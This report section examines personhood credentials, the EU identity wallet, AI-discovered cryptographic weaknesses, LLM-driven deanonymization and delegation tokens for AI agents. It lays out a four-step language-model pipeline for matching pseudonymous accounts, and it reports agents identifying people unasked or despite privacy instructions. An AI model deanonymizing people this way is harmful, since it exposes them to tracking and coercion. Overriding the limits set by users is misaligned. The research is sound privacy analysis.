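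The bound also depends on the worst issuer a service accepts. Porcelli, who derives a similar bound for his own design, notes that if an issuer signs without checking, the bound fails for every site that accepts that issuer. Adler and colleagues suggest that services could favour issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each serve only their own residents, since few people could then hold both credentials. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether someone has already used it. That would lower the real maximum but bring back some of the central control that multiple issuers are meant to avoid.

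Having more issuers can also reduce anonymity. A proof normally reveals who issued the credential, so a credential from a small country's government narrows its holder down to that country's residents. Cryptographers are working on proofs that show the issuer belongs to an accepted group without revealing which member it is.

### A formal definition of personhood

Adler and colleagues outline a protocol but do not prove it secure. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to supply the missing definitions and proofs in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*. Their framework uses two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that the holder is unique and can include basic attributes such as age. People issue verifiable relationship credentials to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world dealings.

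Choudhuri and colleagues define security through "ideal functionalities", which are imaginary, perfectly trustworthy parties that do exactly what the system is supposed to do. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they could not achieve against the imaginary party. Here, that party must guarantee Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability across contexts. The researchers then build efficient protocols that meet these definitions by combining the two kinds of credential with zero-knowledge proofs.

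Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration with the same two credentials. Two open-source programmers, Alice and Bob, meet at an event and issue relationship credentials to each other. Alice later applies for contributor status on a software project and presents her personhood credential along with Bob's endorsement. A project like matplotlib might find the endorsement more useful than the proof of personhood, since it is evidence of how the applicant works. But Bob could endorse a stranger for money. Uniqueness also still depends entirely on the authority that issued Alice's personhood credential, because a proof about the cryptography cannot correct an issuer's mistakes at enrolment.

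### World ID and the European wallet

World ID follows the basic protocol closely. According to Porcelli, its holders present a zero-knowledge proof and a nullifier that differs for each context. "Nullifier" is the technical name for a pseudonym of the *F*(*s*, *A*) kind.

The European Union is starting from national identity. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet will contain identification data that is unique to its holder within that state. The regulation also requires the wallet's technical framework to enable privacy-preserving techniques that ensure unlinkability. *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) notes that the published text mistakenly said "unlikeability" until it was corrected in April 2025.

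Cryptographers object that the wallet's signature formats cannot meet this requirement. The issuer signs the identification data with a conventional algorithm, typically ECDSA. The resulting signature is a long number that the wallet shows every time it presents that credential. Holders can withhold their name and birth date, but the signature still identifies them as surely as a serial number. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023) call it a kind of "super cookie" in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*.

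The proposed fix is batch issuance, in which the wallet receives many copies of the credential, each with a different key and signature, and uses each copy once. Slamanig (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, distinguishes three threats to unlinkability: services sharing data with each other, the issuer acting alone, and the issuer and services working together. Single-use copies protect against the first, because services never see the same signature twice, but not the third, because the issuer made every copy and can recognise any that a service sends back. Lehmann calls unlinkability against an issuer and services working together "impossible" with conventional signatures and concludes that the design does not satisfy the regulation. This is a serious objection, since the issuer here is a government or a body acting for one, and Adler and colleagues require unlinkability even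 when issuers and services collude.

Anonymous credentials would solve the problem, and researchers have had workable designs for over twenty years. According to ISRG, a non-profit that works on internet security, the obstacle is that the signature algorithms best suited to zero-knowledge proofs lack approval from bodies such as NIST, while the approved ones are poorly suited to such proofs. A scheme called Longfellow lets the issuer keep using ECDSA, an approved algorithm, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that they have a valid signature without showing it. Porcelli reports that this takes less than a second on a phone. The European Commission published a specification for Longfellow in January 2026, but its reference wallet app had not enabled the scheme by the autumn.

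The wallet must also produce service-specific pseudonyms on request, but services cannot use them to count people. The current concept uses WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, and does not tie a person's pseudonyms to a single secret. Users may hold several pseudonyms at one service, delete them and create more. These pseudonyms are closer to ordinary usernames than to *F*(*s*, *A*). Mayrhofer and colleagues mention limiting the number of pseudonyms per person as a way to stop a few people from running many troll accounts, and the Commission describes such a limit in its papers as necessary in the long run.

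The digital rights group epicenter.works objected to a draft rule that would give a service the pseudonym together with any identification data it had requested. If that data included the user's name, the pseudonym would not hide the user's identity from the service.

The table compares the designs, using Porcelli's account of their status in late 2026. It covers only what the credential itself reveals.

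| Design | Can services link a person's visits to different sites? | Can the issuer and a service do so together? | Can a service limit accounts per person? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World ID | No | No | Yes | In use |
| EU identification data, same copy each time | Yes | Yes | Yes, by recognising the copy | Wallets due December 2026 |
| EU identification data, single-use copies | No | Yes | No | Under discussion |
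| EU wallet pseudonym, shown alone | No | No | No | Wallets must support it |
| EU zero-knowledge proof | No | No | No, because the specifications omit pseudonyms | Off in the reference app |

Porcelli proposes a way to use the European wallets sooner. The holder shows their identification data to one intermediary, which issues the holder *k* tokens per period using blind signatures, a technique for signing something without seeing it. Each visit to a site uses one token, and the intermediary cannot recognise a token when a site receives it. For now the limit applies to each wallet pseudonym rather than each person, because people can create more pseudonyms. Sites also get no lasting pseudonym, so they cannot ban a visitor for the rest of the period. The scheme would work for keeping crawlers off a news site but not for moderating a forum.

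### Can AI break the cryptography?

Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI systems "cannot bypass state-of-the-art cryptographic systems". They gave factoring very large numbers as an example of a problem that neither humans nor AI could solve efficiently. AI systems have since become very good at finding weaknesses in cryptography.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that researchers using an AI model had seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had found a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK result is easy to check because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys.

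A more important announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that US agencies had described the discoveries in different terms on 2 December, as "a significant threat" in one notice and as posing no immediate and widespread threat in another.

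The post-quantum standards replace methods based on factoring and on discrete logarithms, the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. The companies recommend switching to those standards, so the flaws are probably in the older methods. That is bad for personhood credentials, many of which depend on elliptic curves. The damage would depend on which part of the protocol failed.

- **The issuer's signature.** Someone who could forge it could create any number of people who do not exist. Services could not pick out the forgeries, because a proof based on a forged credential looks just like a genuine one. Longfellow would not help, since it proves possession of an ECDSA signature and a forged signature would pass. A public list of commitments avoids this particular risk.
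- **The zero-knowledge proof.** Many of the shortest proofs, including those World ID has used, also depend on elliptic curves. An attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could prove false statements and would not need a credential at all. Proofs based on hash functions avoid this but are larger.
- **The pseudonym.** If *F* is a hash function, attacks on factoring or discrete logarithms do not touch it. Some designs build *F* from elliptic curves instead. Breaking those would reveal *s* and connect all of a person's pseudonyms, including old ones in leaked databases.

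An anonymous credential scheme can still protect its holders' privacy after a break that lets attackers forge credentials and makes the count of people unreliable. In BBS#, a scheme proposed for the European wallet, protection against forgery depends on an elliptic-curve assumption, but the anonymity of the proofs is statistical, according to a summary published by IACR (2025). Even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn essentially nothing about the holder from such a proof. But a pseudonym added to the proof needs its own protection.

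The 2024 premise is therefore no longer safe as a general claim about AI. A narrower version still holds, since nobody has publicly shown that AI can forge a current personhood credential or break the post-quantum standards. But the joint statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected, and an issuer planning a ten-year system should not rely on them. Willison (2026) quotes Green's more hopeful view that AI has become good at this work at the best possible time, when the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms and can test the new ones more thoroughly.

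Replacing an issuer's signature algorithm is fairly simple if credentials expire often, because holders get the new signature when they renew. Replacing *F* is harder, because it changes everyone's pseudonyms at once. To keep banned users from returning during the changeover, a service would have to ask each holder to prove that their old and new pseudonyms come from the same *s*, and check the old one against its blocklist.

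## How pseudonyms are exposed without a court

A personhood credential hides the link between a person's pseudonyms, but it doesn't hide their network address, card number or posts. Anyone who can match these across sites can link the pseudonyms without breaking the cryptography, and language models have recently made posts easier to match.

### Addresses, browsers and payments

When Lena visits the forum and the ticket seller from home, both record the same IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection. If the two companies compare logs, they will see that 7f3a and c09e keep connecting from the same address. Her internet provider can match that address to a subscriber. A whole household or office may share an address, so the match is only a lead. But companies suing private citizens over file-sharing in the 2000s relied on treating an IP address as a person's identity, as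 Diehm and Royer (2026) recall in *The Digital Identity Event Horizon*.

A site can also expose IP addresses by accident. Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum, calculated usernames partly from posters' IP addresses. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Florian Ederer and two colleagues used this to recover the addresses behind 66% of posts. There are only about four billion addresses of the older type (IPv4), so a computer can try them all, as it could with passport numbers.

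Lena can hide her IP address behind a relay, but her browser still reveals its language, time zone, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. This combination, called a browser fingerprint, is often unusual enough to recognise her by, and deleting cookies doesn't change it. Tor Browser, which sends traffic through several relays, reduces the problem by making its users' browsers look alike.

Payment is a stronger link to a name. The ticket seller knows which pseudonym used a card, and the bank knows whose card it is, so Lena's privacy depends on nobody combining their records. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls this kind of separation "very tenuous" in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), because phone numbers and similar details leak all the time.

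### Small groups of holders

Buterin notes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out anyone in the world. Each bit is a yes-or-no fact that halves the number of possible people, and 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. An observer who knows only that Lena is one of World's 18 million users still needs about 24 bits to identify her, but would need only about ten if they knew her credential came from a particular hospital with 1,000 employees. A post that mentions night shifts, nursing and twins might be enough for her colleagues to recognize her.

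Attributes narrow the group in the same way. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of postcode, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. If a service asked for a zero-knowledge proof of each, the three answers would single out most people even if the proofs were flawless. A service that needs to know whether someone is an adult should therefore ask whether they are over 18 rather than when they were born.

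Timing can also reveal who is behind a pseudonym. If an issuer enrols only one person in an afternoon and a new account appears at a service two minutes after the enrolment, anyone with both sets of logs can guess whose account it is.

### Matching accounts with language models

Personal details in posts have always been a risk, but piecing them together used to take a patient investigator. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it automatically. Their test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their posts. An AI agent then searched the web for each person, using a summary of them. It correctly named 226, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

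For larger groups the researchers built a pipeline with four steps.

1. A model reads each account's posts and extracts lasting facts about the writer, such as their profession, city and hobbies.
2. The software turns each set of facts into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and shortlists the nearest candidates.
3. A stronger model compares the shortlist with the person sought and picks one candidate or none.
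4. The software ranks the proposed matches by confidence, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

The table gives the results. Recall is the share of targets the attack correctly identified, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

| Attack | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with web search | 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Agent with web search | 25 academics on Reddit | 52% | 72% |
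| Agent with web search | 36 people asking for career advice on Reddit | 25% | 90% |
| Agent with web search | 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |
| Pipeline | 987 LinkedIn users, among 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Pipeline | 5,000 Reddit users, from their posts at least a year apart, among 10,000 candidates | about 33% | 99% |
| Pipeline | 9,781 Reddit users, from film opinions alone | 2.8% | 99% |

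An older statistical method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at 99% precision. Most of the improvement came from the third step. Without it, the pipeline found 4.4%.

The more people write, the easier they are to find. Among the film fans, at 90% precision, the pipeline identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates offers only limited protection. On the LinkedIn task, also at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. On the fitted line, recall falls by about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in candidates. That would leave 45% at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million, though those figures lie far outside the data.

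These tests mostly assume that the person sought is somewhere among the candidates. Let *π* be the share of people sought for whom this is true. Of those people, the attacker finds a share *t* and matches a share *w* to the wrong candidate. For people who are not among the candidates, the attacker wrongly names someone in a share *g* of cases. Then

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*g*).

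Suppose *t* is 50% and *w* and *g* are both 2%. If everyone sought is among the candidates, 96% of the guesses are right. If only one in 100 is, precision drops to 20%, and the attacker has to guess much less often to remain accurate. Lermen and colleagues calculate that a version of their attack would still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is weak, because that precision allows only about one wrong guess per million people without a match. The test included 5,000 such people, too few to establish so low an error rate even if the attack made no wrong guesses about them.

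The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. The Hacker News users and the two small Reddit groups had publicly linked their accounts or used their real names. In the two large Reddit tests, the researchers split one person's posts into two profiles, which are more alike than two accounts that someone keeps apart. Lermen and colleagues accept that these biases may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. The test on redacted interviews was more realistic, but from 125 scientists the researchers chose the 33 who discussed their past work, and they had to judge the matches by hand.

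Wen and Li (2026) show in *AgentDoxx* that how often AI agents can identify people depends heavily on which people are tested. They wrote 822 synthetic interviews using facts about real people who had hosted public question sessions on Reddit, and the best agents named the person in 47–48% of cases. Among 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The real figure could be higher, because nobody has a list of the interviewees' names to check against. The difference still suggests that most ordinary people are much harder to identify than those with a public profile.

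An attacker can choose to act only on the guesses that an agent marks as high-confidence, though. For the six strongest configurations that Wen and Li tested with web search, 89–97% of those guesses were correct. Masking names and places in the text gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that agents had identified, 85% were still identified by at least one agent after masking.

Model companies could try to make their systems refuse such work. Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues found agents linking records to individuals even without being asked. Wen and Li cut accuracy from 75% to 22% by adding privacy instructions, but the agent had already retrieved the name in 37% of the responses that withheld it.

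Users can disguise their writing style. Buterin has published anonymously by writing in another language and having a model on his own computer translate the text into English. That should help against stylometry, which identifies authors by features such as sentence structure and use of common words. It helps less against Lermen's pipeline, which relies mainly on what people say, because translation preserves details such as night shifts and twins.

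Separate pseudonyms therefore protect Lena only as far as she keeps the contents of her accounts separate. The stable pseudonym that lets a forum enforce a ban also collects years of her posts in one place. Changing the pseudonym every month would break up that record, but bans would end with each change. The credential still helps against mass tracking. Two services can match a shared serial number across millions of users for almost nothing and without errors. Running the web-search agent on all 18 million World users would cost $18 million to $72 million at the study's prices, and it would miss many of them. But the study used models from late 2025, and prices and error rates are likely to fall.

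This kind of exposure probably most affects people who write their own posts, because an operator who leaves the writing to an AI agent reveals fewer facts about their own life. The agent MJ Rathbun left a long public record, but Shambaugh still could not identify its operator.

### Stolen identity documents

Someone who steals a photo of an ID along with a username can identify the user without inferring anything. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder seeking a ransom had broken into 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which 5CA had used to review appeals about users' ages. The intruder also accessed names, usernames, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff,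 and some billing details, including purchase histories and the last four digits of cards. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, though they had an interest in a high figure, as Discord had in a low one.

A far larger breach came to light in September 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that criminals were selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Three days later IDScan, which checks documents for businesses such as banks, gun shops and cannabis retailers, confirmed that intruders might have copied its customers' data. Smalley (2026) notes in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the company did not say how many people were affected and had told search engines not to list its statement.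 McConvey (2026) argues in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* that the breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving credentials.

That is true for some of these checks. A basic personhood credential would not have protected Discord's users, because it proves that someone is a person without revealing their age. A credential that also carried an age attribute could have let them prove they were old enough without sending a photo, so 5CA would have held no photos of them. The intruder would still have obtained the email addresses, IP addresses, billing details and support messages. Users without a credential would still have had to send a document, and many of them would end up at an appeals desk. A credential also cannot replace the scan where a business, such as a bank, has to know the customer's name.

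Credentials can also move the risk to the issuer. A private issuer that keeps copies of passports is as attractive a target as 5CA was. One issuer that deletes each image after enrolment is safer than dozens of services that each keep a copy, but users have to trust the issuer to delete the images.

### Forcing someone to reveal the secret

All of Lena's pseudonyms come from her secret, *s*. Someone who makes her hand it over can calculate her pseudonym, *F*(*s*, *A*), for every service whose label they know. They can then look for these pseudonyms in a leaked database, on a public blockchain or in the records of a company that cooperates. They may also be able to use *s* to sign in as her.

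Buterin points out that governments and employers can demand *s*. The United States had already begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and an employer could set a similar condition for a job. If Lena has ordinary usernames, she can leave an account off the list, and the official may never find out. But an official who has *s* can check whether the list is complete, so in this respect a cryptographic credential can leave her worse off than having none.

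Designers can use an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) to make the pseudonym depend on both *s* and a key *k* that several outside computers hold in shares. In a typical version, Lena's phone turns *s* and the service's label into a point *X* on an elliptic curve, multiplies it by a random number *b*, and sends *bX* to the computers. They send back *kbX*. Her phone removes *b* to get *kX* and uses that to calculate the pseudonym. The computers never see *X*, and someone who has only *s* cannot calculate *kX* without their help.

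The company TACEO offers a service of this kind, and its documentation lists as users World and zkPassport, which builds credentials from passports. TACEO claims that even if a secret leaks, attackers would have to compromise several of the computers to trace its owner. That depends on the computers refusing requests from a thief, who could otherwise send the same requests as Lena's phone. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, lets users replace their keys, which should help after a theft. Replacing keys is little use to someone whose coercer is standing next to them, because a forced request looks the same as a willing one.

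Buterin suggests having the service take part in the calculation, so that a person could not prove which pseudonym is theirs without the operator's help. He concedes that this only makes coercion harder, and the service would have to stay online.

### Buterin's case against one ID per person

Besides coercion, Buterin objects to one-per-person identity because of how services are likely to use it. The cryptography would let a social network give each person several unconnected accounts, but he expects that companies will usually allow only one because that suits their business. Today an ordinary person can get about five Google accounts and keep one identity for family and another for everything else. A strict one-per-person rule would remove that option, however good the zero-knowledge proofs were. Buterin thinks such a system could leave people with less practical pseudonymity than they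 have now.

Buterin also rejects the opposite approach of simply charging for accounts. If *N* identities cost *N* times as much as one, rich users can buy as much influence as they like. In his example, a user with ten times the resources of another gets ten times the votes and has ten times as much at stake in the outcome. Each vote is therefore worth ten times as much to them, and their total benefit is a hundred times as large. To offset this, he would ideally have *N* identities cost *N*² units, with the first costing one unit, the second three and the third five. Five identities would cost 25 units, which might be affordable, while a thousand would cost a million.

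Nobody can make a third identity harder for Lena to get without knowing that she already has two. Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes "pluralistic identity" as an approximation. People could build up several identities through endorsements from different communities, or services could accept many kinds of ID, as most do now. Each further ID is harder to get than the last, so nobody has to count how many a person has. A person whose eyes cannot be scanned may still have a passport. This works only as long as no single form of ID covers nearly everyone. If one did, services could demand it and accept nothing else.

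Adler and colleagues' bounded credentials partly solve this, since Lena can have her second persona back on a service that allows several accounts per credential. They don't protect her against coercion, because all the accounts under one credential come from the same *s*. Buterin adds that any fixed number of identities is risky if everybody knows it, because an official who knows that everyone has five can demand all five.

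Credentials from several issuers offer better protection, since each has its own secret and an official may not know which issuers Lena has used. Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, but the two sides still disagree about the limit. To keep a harasser out, a service needs to know the most times that person can come back, and anyone coercing Lena can use the same number to judge whether she is hiding something.

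### Chilling effects

People may also stay silent because they think somebody could trace them, even if nobody is. Germany's Constitutional Court made this argument in its 1983 ruling on the national census, saying that a person who is unsure whether anyone is recording their unusual behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour" (quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025).

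On this view, a credential's effect on speech depends on its users' beliefs as well as its cryptography. Lena cannot inspect the proof her phone sends. She knows she scanned her passport last week and that a political forum now asks for the resulting credential. If she doubts that the credential is separate from her passport, she may not post, even if the system is perfectly unlinkable. Adler and colleagues accept this and list confidence in the credentials' privacy among the conditions for free expression.

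The best-known evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia, which *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites. Penney found that traffic to articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped significantly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance became public. The readers had no particular reason to think anyone was watching them individually, so the drop supports the idea that a general belief in surveillance is enough to deter people. But interest in those subjects may have been changing for other reasons, and reading an article is different from posting an opinion.

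The evidence from China is mixed. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) cites early studies suggesting that censorship there did not substantially increase self-censorship, and research linking people's avoidance of political discussion to fear of surveillance or criticism. It also cites findings that many Facebook users hold back posts at the last minute and that seeing disagreeable views discourages people from sharing their own. Friends, relatives and hostile strangers can evidently silence people without state involvement. A pseudonym protects against some of that pressure, and a credential that kept out repeat harassers might encourage some people to speak.

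None of these studies measured what happens when a forum begins to require a personhood credential. In DiResta's survey, only about a quarter of respondents said they would use one for social media. Some of the others may have feared being traced, but some may have thought the credential wasn't worth the trouble. A forum could study the effect by requiring the credential from a random half of its new members and comparing what the two halves post, especially on subjects people would rather not discuss under their own names.

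## How an AI agent acts under a person's credential

So far Lena has opened her own accounts and bought her own tickets. If she asks an AI agent to buy the tickets, the seller may receive the same clicks, but it now matters who is making them and on whose authority.

An agent that logs in with Lena's password, or uses her secret *s*, is impersonating her. The seller believes it is dealing with Lena, whether or not she agreed. The hidden hand-over of accounts is itself a problem. An agent that has its own key and shows the seller Lena's signed permission is openly acting for her. An agent may also disclose that it is software without showing whom it works for, as MJ Rathbun did.

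Impersonation is the easiest to set up, because websites already accept passwords, but its risks to Lena outweigh that convenience. An agent that holds *s* could link all her accounts, and each service would record the agent's actions as her own. Delegation, in which a principal openly grants limited and revocable authority, is meant to avoid both problems.

### The delegation token

OAuth 2.0, a widely used web standard, provides a simple form of delegation. It lets someone allow a calendar app to read their airline bookings without giving the app their airline password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard to AI agents, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action.

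The paper's design uses three tokens, which are small signed data files. An ID token describes the user and comes from an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people when they log in elsewhere. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its limitations. A delegation token, signed by the user, links the other two and states what the agent may do. The limitations can matter as much as the permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a text-only agent reads a patient's records for a doctor but cannot process a specialist's video. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a human watch the video.

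A personhood credential can take the place of the ID token. One way of combining them works like this:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys. It gives the public key to Lena's phone and keeps the private key to sign its requests.
2. Lena's phone writes a delegation token *D*. The token contains the agent's public key, the permitted actions, limits on quantity or money, an expiry time, and an address where services can check whether Lena has revoked it. The phone signs *D*.
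3. The phone calculates Lena's pseudonym for the service, *F*(*s*, *A*), and makes the usual zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a valid credential. It includes a hash of *D* in the proof, so that nobody can attach the proof to a different token.
4. The agent sends the token and the proof to the service. It signs each request together with a fresh random number from the service, which makes a copied token useless to anyone without the agent's private key.
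5. The service checks the signatures, the proof, the limits and the expiry time, and asks the revocation address whether *D* is still valid. It then carries out the request and keeps a record of what it checked.
6. If Lena changes her mind, she revokes *D*, and services refuse the agent's next request.

The agent never receives *s*. But if Lena's phone signed every token with the same key, services could compare keys and link her accounts, as they could with a serial number. Reusing the agent's key would also link them, so the phone and the agent each need a new key for each service. Whoever runs the revocation address can also see which services check a token, and when. Tokens that expire within minutes need fewer of these checks, but the phone has to sign new ones more often.

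Lena also has to express her wishes as rules that a computer can enforce. Two models may interpret "Get good seats, nothing too expensive" differently, and a malicious web page could cause an agent to ignore it. South and colleagues therefore want the binding limits written in a formal language, preferably as limits on what the agent can access, such as particular files, sites or sums of money. A model can translate the user's sentence into rules, which the user approves before signing. But people can miss errors in the translation, and they stop reading approval requests if an agent sends too many.

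### Buying two concert tickets

Lena's phone signs a token that lets the agent view the seating plan and buy up to two seats from this seller for at most €150 in total, before midnight on Thursday. The seller receives the token with the pseudonym c09e, the same one it saw when Lena bought tickets herself. The seller allows each person two seats per concert, so it looks up c09e and finds no earlier purchases for this one. If Lena had sent fifty agents, they would all have used c09e and shared the same two-seat limit.

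The agent starts a sub-agent, a cheaper model that compares the available seats. Lena's phone plays no part in this. The agent signs a further token with its own private key, letting the sub-agent view the seating plan for ten minutes but not buy anything. The sub-agent presents the whole chain of tokens, and the seller checks that each one stays within the one before it. If token *i* permits the set of actions *S*ᵢ until time *t*ᵢ, the next token must satisfy

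*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *t*ᵢ.

However long the chain, no sub-agent can then do anything that Lena did not permit.

That rule doesn't work for money. Suppose the agent lets two sub-agents buy one seat each for up to €150. Each token is within Lena's limit, but the sub-agents could spend €300 between them. The seller has to keep a running total for Lena's original token and reserve each amount against her limit before completing the purchase, in case both requests arrive at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that makes this kind of reservation, with limits on single transactions and on the total, before it issues a credential valid for only one transaction. If the agent shopped at several sellers, no one seller would know the total. A payment company could keep count, but it would then see everything Lena's agents buy.

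A sub-agent run by another company may not be able to interpret Lena's rules in the form her own agent uses. South and colleagues suggest that the sub-agent send back a formal statement of its permissions as it interprets them, which the user or the first agent approves and logs.

The sub-agent finds two seats at €70 each and the agent buys them. Several companies have built protocols for this step. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in a signed mandate tied to a hash of the transaction, so a mandate for €140 fails if someone changes the price to €240. The protocol also returns a receipt. *Provable Authority* also lists an agent checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, and a Visa standard that authenticates agents to merchants.

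On Thursday morning Lena decides she wants the agent to stop, so she revokes the token. The sub-agents' tokens fail too, because they depend on it, but she still owns the seats.

### How much the service learns about the principal

South and colleagues leave open how firmly the ID token should identify the user. It could rest on an email account, a staff login or a verified legal identity. In their basic design the identity provider handles every login, so it can track Lena's agents across services. The provider could give each service a different pseudonym for her, which stops the services from matching their records. But it would still know that all the pseudonyms belong to Lena, and someone with a court order could ask it for that information.

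In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system. Most AI systems were still chatbots, so an instance was roughly one chat session. Like an aircraft's tail number, the ID would lead to records about that instance, such as earlier incidents. It could also include the user's identity in a form that only government authorities could read. Chan and colleagues thought this might be appropriate only when the stakes were high, such as when a company's AI system operated critical infrastructure, and they warned that anyone who obtained the identity could pass it on. They also wanted services to stay open to AI systems without IDs.

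World's proof-of-human tools for agents, which Singal reported in October 2026, are meant to show that a person exists without naming them. World does not ask for a name at enrolment, so it has no name to disclose. If the tools follow the ordinary World ID protocol, a ticket seller would see the same pseudonym for all of a person's agents and could limit or ban them together. The seller could not tell from the proof whether the person had bought the World ID from someone else.

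| Design | What the service learns about the principal | Can it count one person's agents together? | Who can supply a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, ordinary login | Whatever is in the ID token, possibly a legal name | Only if the provider limits accounts per person | The provider, and the service if it received the name |
| South and colleagues, separate pseudonym for each service | A lasting pseudonym | Only if the provider limits accounts per person | The provider, if it knows the name |
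| Chan and colleagues, identity readable only by authorities | No name | Only if the ID also has a user identifier the service can see | Authorities, and whoever recorded the identity |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym based on one credential | Yes, up to the number of credentials the person holds | Nobody, through the credential |

A state can also run the binding between agents and people itself, as China does.

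The personhood credential is clearly the best fit for a ticket seller, which mainly needs to count people and ban cheats. But an agent can injure someone who never used the service that admitted it, and who had no say in the design. A service has little reason to collect names, and risk leaking them, for a stranger's benefit.

A deposit might give the stranger some compensation without exposing the principal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance. If Lena put down €200, a cheated seller could claim it without learning her name. However, somebody would have to judge the claim, and a deposit that ordinary users could afford would do little to repair a reputation.

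### The two links a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by an agent has to connect the harmful act to a particular agent, and then connect that agent to the principal they want to hold responsible.

A request signed with an agent's key is good evidence linking the request to that agent, because it shows that whoever held the key sent it. The name a program gives in its web requests proves little, since any program can send the same name. Chan and colleagues describe attackers altering an ID in transit, forging one under someone else's name, or using a genuine ID for a different AI system. Ramil and colleagues add that an operator could register a harmless model and secretly replace it with a malicious one. They propose comparing a fingerprint of the registered model with how the agent actually behaves. This may catch a crude swap but is less likely to catch a model that behaves normally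 until it matters.

A delegation token links an agent to its principal because only the principal's key could have signed it. The principal can still claim that somebody stole the key, a defence that Ramil and colleagues list among the threats to any such system. Sub-agents add steps between the agent and the principal. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user asks an AI system to run an influence campaign, and the system creates many more instances, each targeting one person. If each instance's ID leads back to the original, an investigator who catches one can find the source.

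Without signed tokens, a claimant has to piece the links together from logs, payments and account records. If each link is 70% likely and the uncertainties are independent, the chance that both links hold is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If the act passed through two sub-agents, there are four links, and the chance falls to 24%. If those four links were signed and each was 99% reliable, the chance would be 96%. Courts don't usually multiply probabilities like this, but a chain of uncertain links is still weaker evidence than any one link alone.

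An organisation that runs every agent involved can keep such records itself, but on the open internet no single organisation controls both sides of an interaction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these open environments as having no central governing authority and lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

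### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

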